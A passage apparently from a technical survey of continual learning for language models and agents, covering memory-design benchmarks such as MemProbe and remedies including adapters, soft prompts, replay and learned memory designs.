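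The agent goes through a stream once, goes through it again, and then attempts held-out tasks. These three tests bear on plasticity, stability and generalisation respectively. Shu and colleagues used them to compare memory designs that leave the model's weights unchanged. They also built their own, MemProbe, which stores past interactions, insights and skills and discards unreliable ones. (The psychology-based test above shares the name but is unrelated.)

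Memory designs differed little on naive streams, but their plasticity differed clearly on compositional streams. On naive streams and held-out tasks, memory often helped little and sometimes made the agent worse. Scores from Shu and colleagues listed on Wizwand, a site that tracks results from papers, fit this pattern. Accuracy on held-out coding problems was 71.7% after a compositional stream and 70.8% after a naive one.

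The result affects how to interpret other benchmarks. A memory design may look useless because the stream contained nothing it could reuse, or look good because its designers tested it on closely related tasks. Inamdar and colleagues found a similar dependence in image networks, where practice on the next few tasks helped with later ones only if the tasks overlapped.

Newer benchmarks have longer and more realistic streams. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) simulates office work with 19 applications and nearly 24,000 input files, and an agent must pass each level to unlock the next. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) gives agents a sequence of machine-learning research projects and tracks how earlier projects affect the agents' starting points, the approaches they try and their results. In *ContinualSkillBench*, stronger models benefited more reliably than weaker ones from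 maintaining a collection of skills.

### Remedies and their tests

The safest way to fine-tune is to keep what is specific to each task in a separate, removable part. If developers train only a soft prompt or an adapter, the model returns to its original state when they remove it, and its in-context learning is unharmed. Accuracy on the task itself is usually somewhat lower. In the experiments of Wang, Si and colleagues, a soft prompt alone reached 73.6% on OpenbookQA, a set of science questions, compared with 77.2% for ordinary fine-tuning and 81.6% for the two-stage method. The model also learns nothing from the task that could help with related ones, as French helped with German.

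Replay can limit forgetting when the weights themselves have to change. Korte and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which a language model needed more replay when its training data changed more sharply, from a general text collection to German web pages. In experiments by Zheng and colleagues and in *GAIN*, consolidation penalties also reduced forgetting in language models with adapters, but both studies measured performance on the old tasks, not the ability to learn other tasks from a prompt. *Agent-Dice* (2026) merges the weight updates from different tasks and strengthens what they share. It did well on agents that use software tools and graphical interfaces.

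Lampinen and Chaudhry combine fine-tuning with in-context learning. They put the training data in the prompt, let the model draw inferences from it, and add those inferences to the fine-tuning data. This improved generalisation on various splits of their datasets and on other benchmarks, but it doesn't address what the model forgets when it learns from new data.

An agent with external memory can keep a separate store for each kind of task, much like training separate adapters. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) tests this on program repair, with nine families of bugs over 12 rounds and three of the families coming back later. In each round, the agent learns from only four tasks, and any change to its memory must pass a check on four others. After the last round, two more tasks per family test the memory. This is closer to few-shot conditions than most tests of memory,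 but the families were designed to be distinct. On an unlabelled stream, the agent must also work out which store to use, and a wrong choice gives it the wrong lessons.

The design of the memory can also be learned. Xiong, Hu and Clune (2026), in *Learning to Continually Learn via Meta-learning Agentic Memory Designs*, had an agent write and test programs that store, update and retrieve experience. The designs it found beat the best hand-made ones in all four domains tested. This is meta-continual learning with code in place of weights, and it probably has the same weakness, which is that a design can only be as general as the tasks used to select it.

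Updating the design during deployment would avoid this, and *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) proposes such a system. An inner loop updates the stored knowledge, while an outer loop uses results on tasks to change how the agent manages it. But the outer loop learns from a changing stream, like the outer loop of MAML, so rules for managing memory that suit the latest tasks could replace rules that suited earlier ones.
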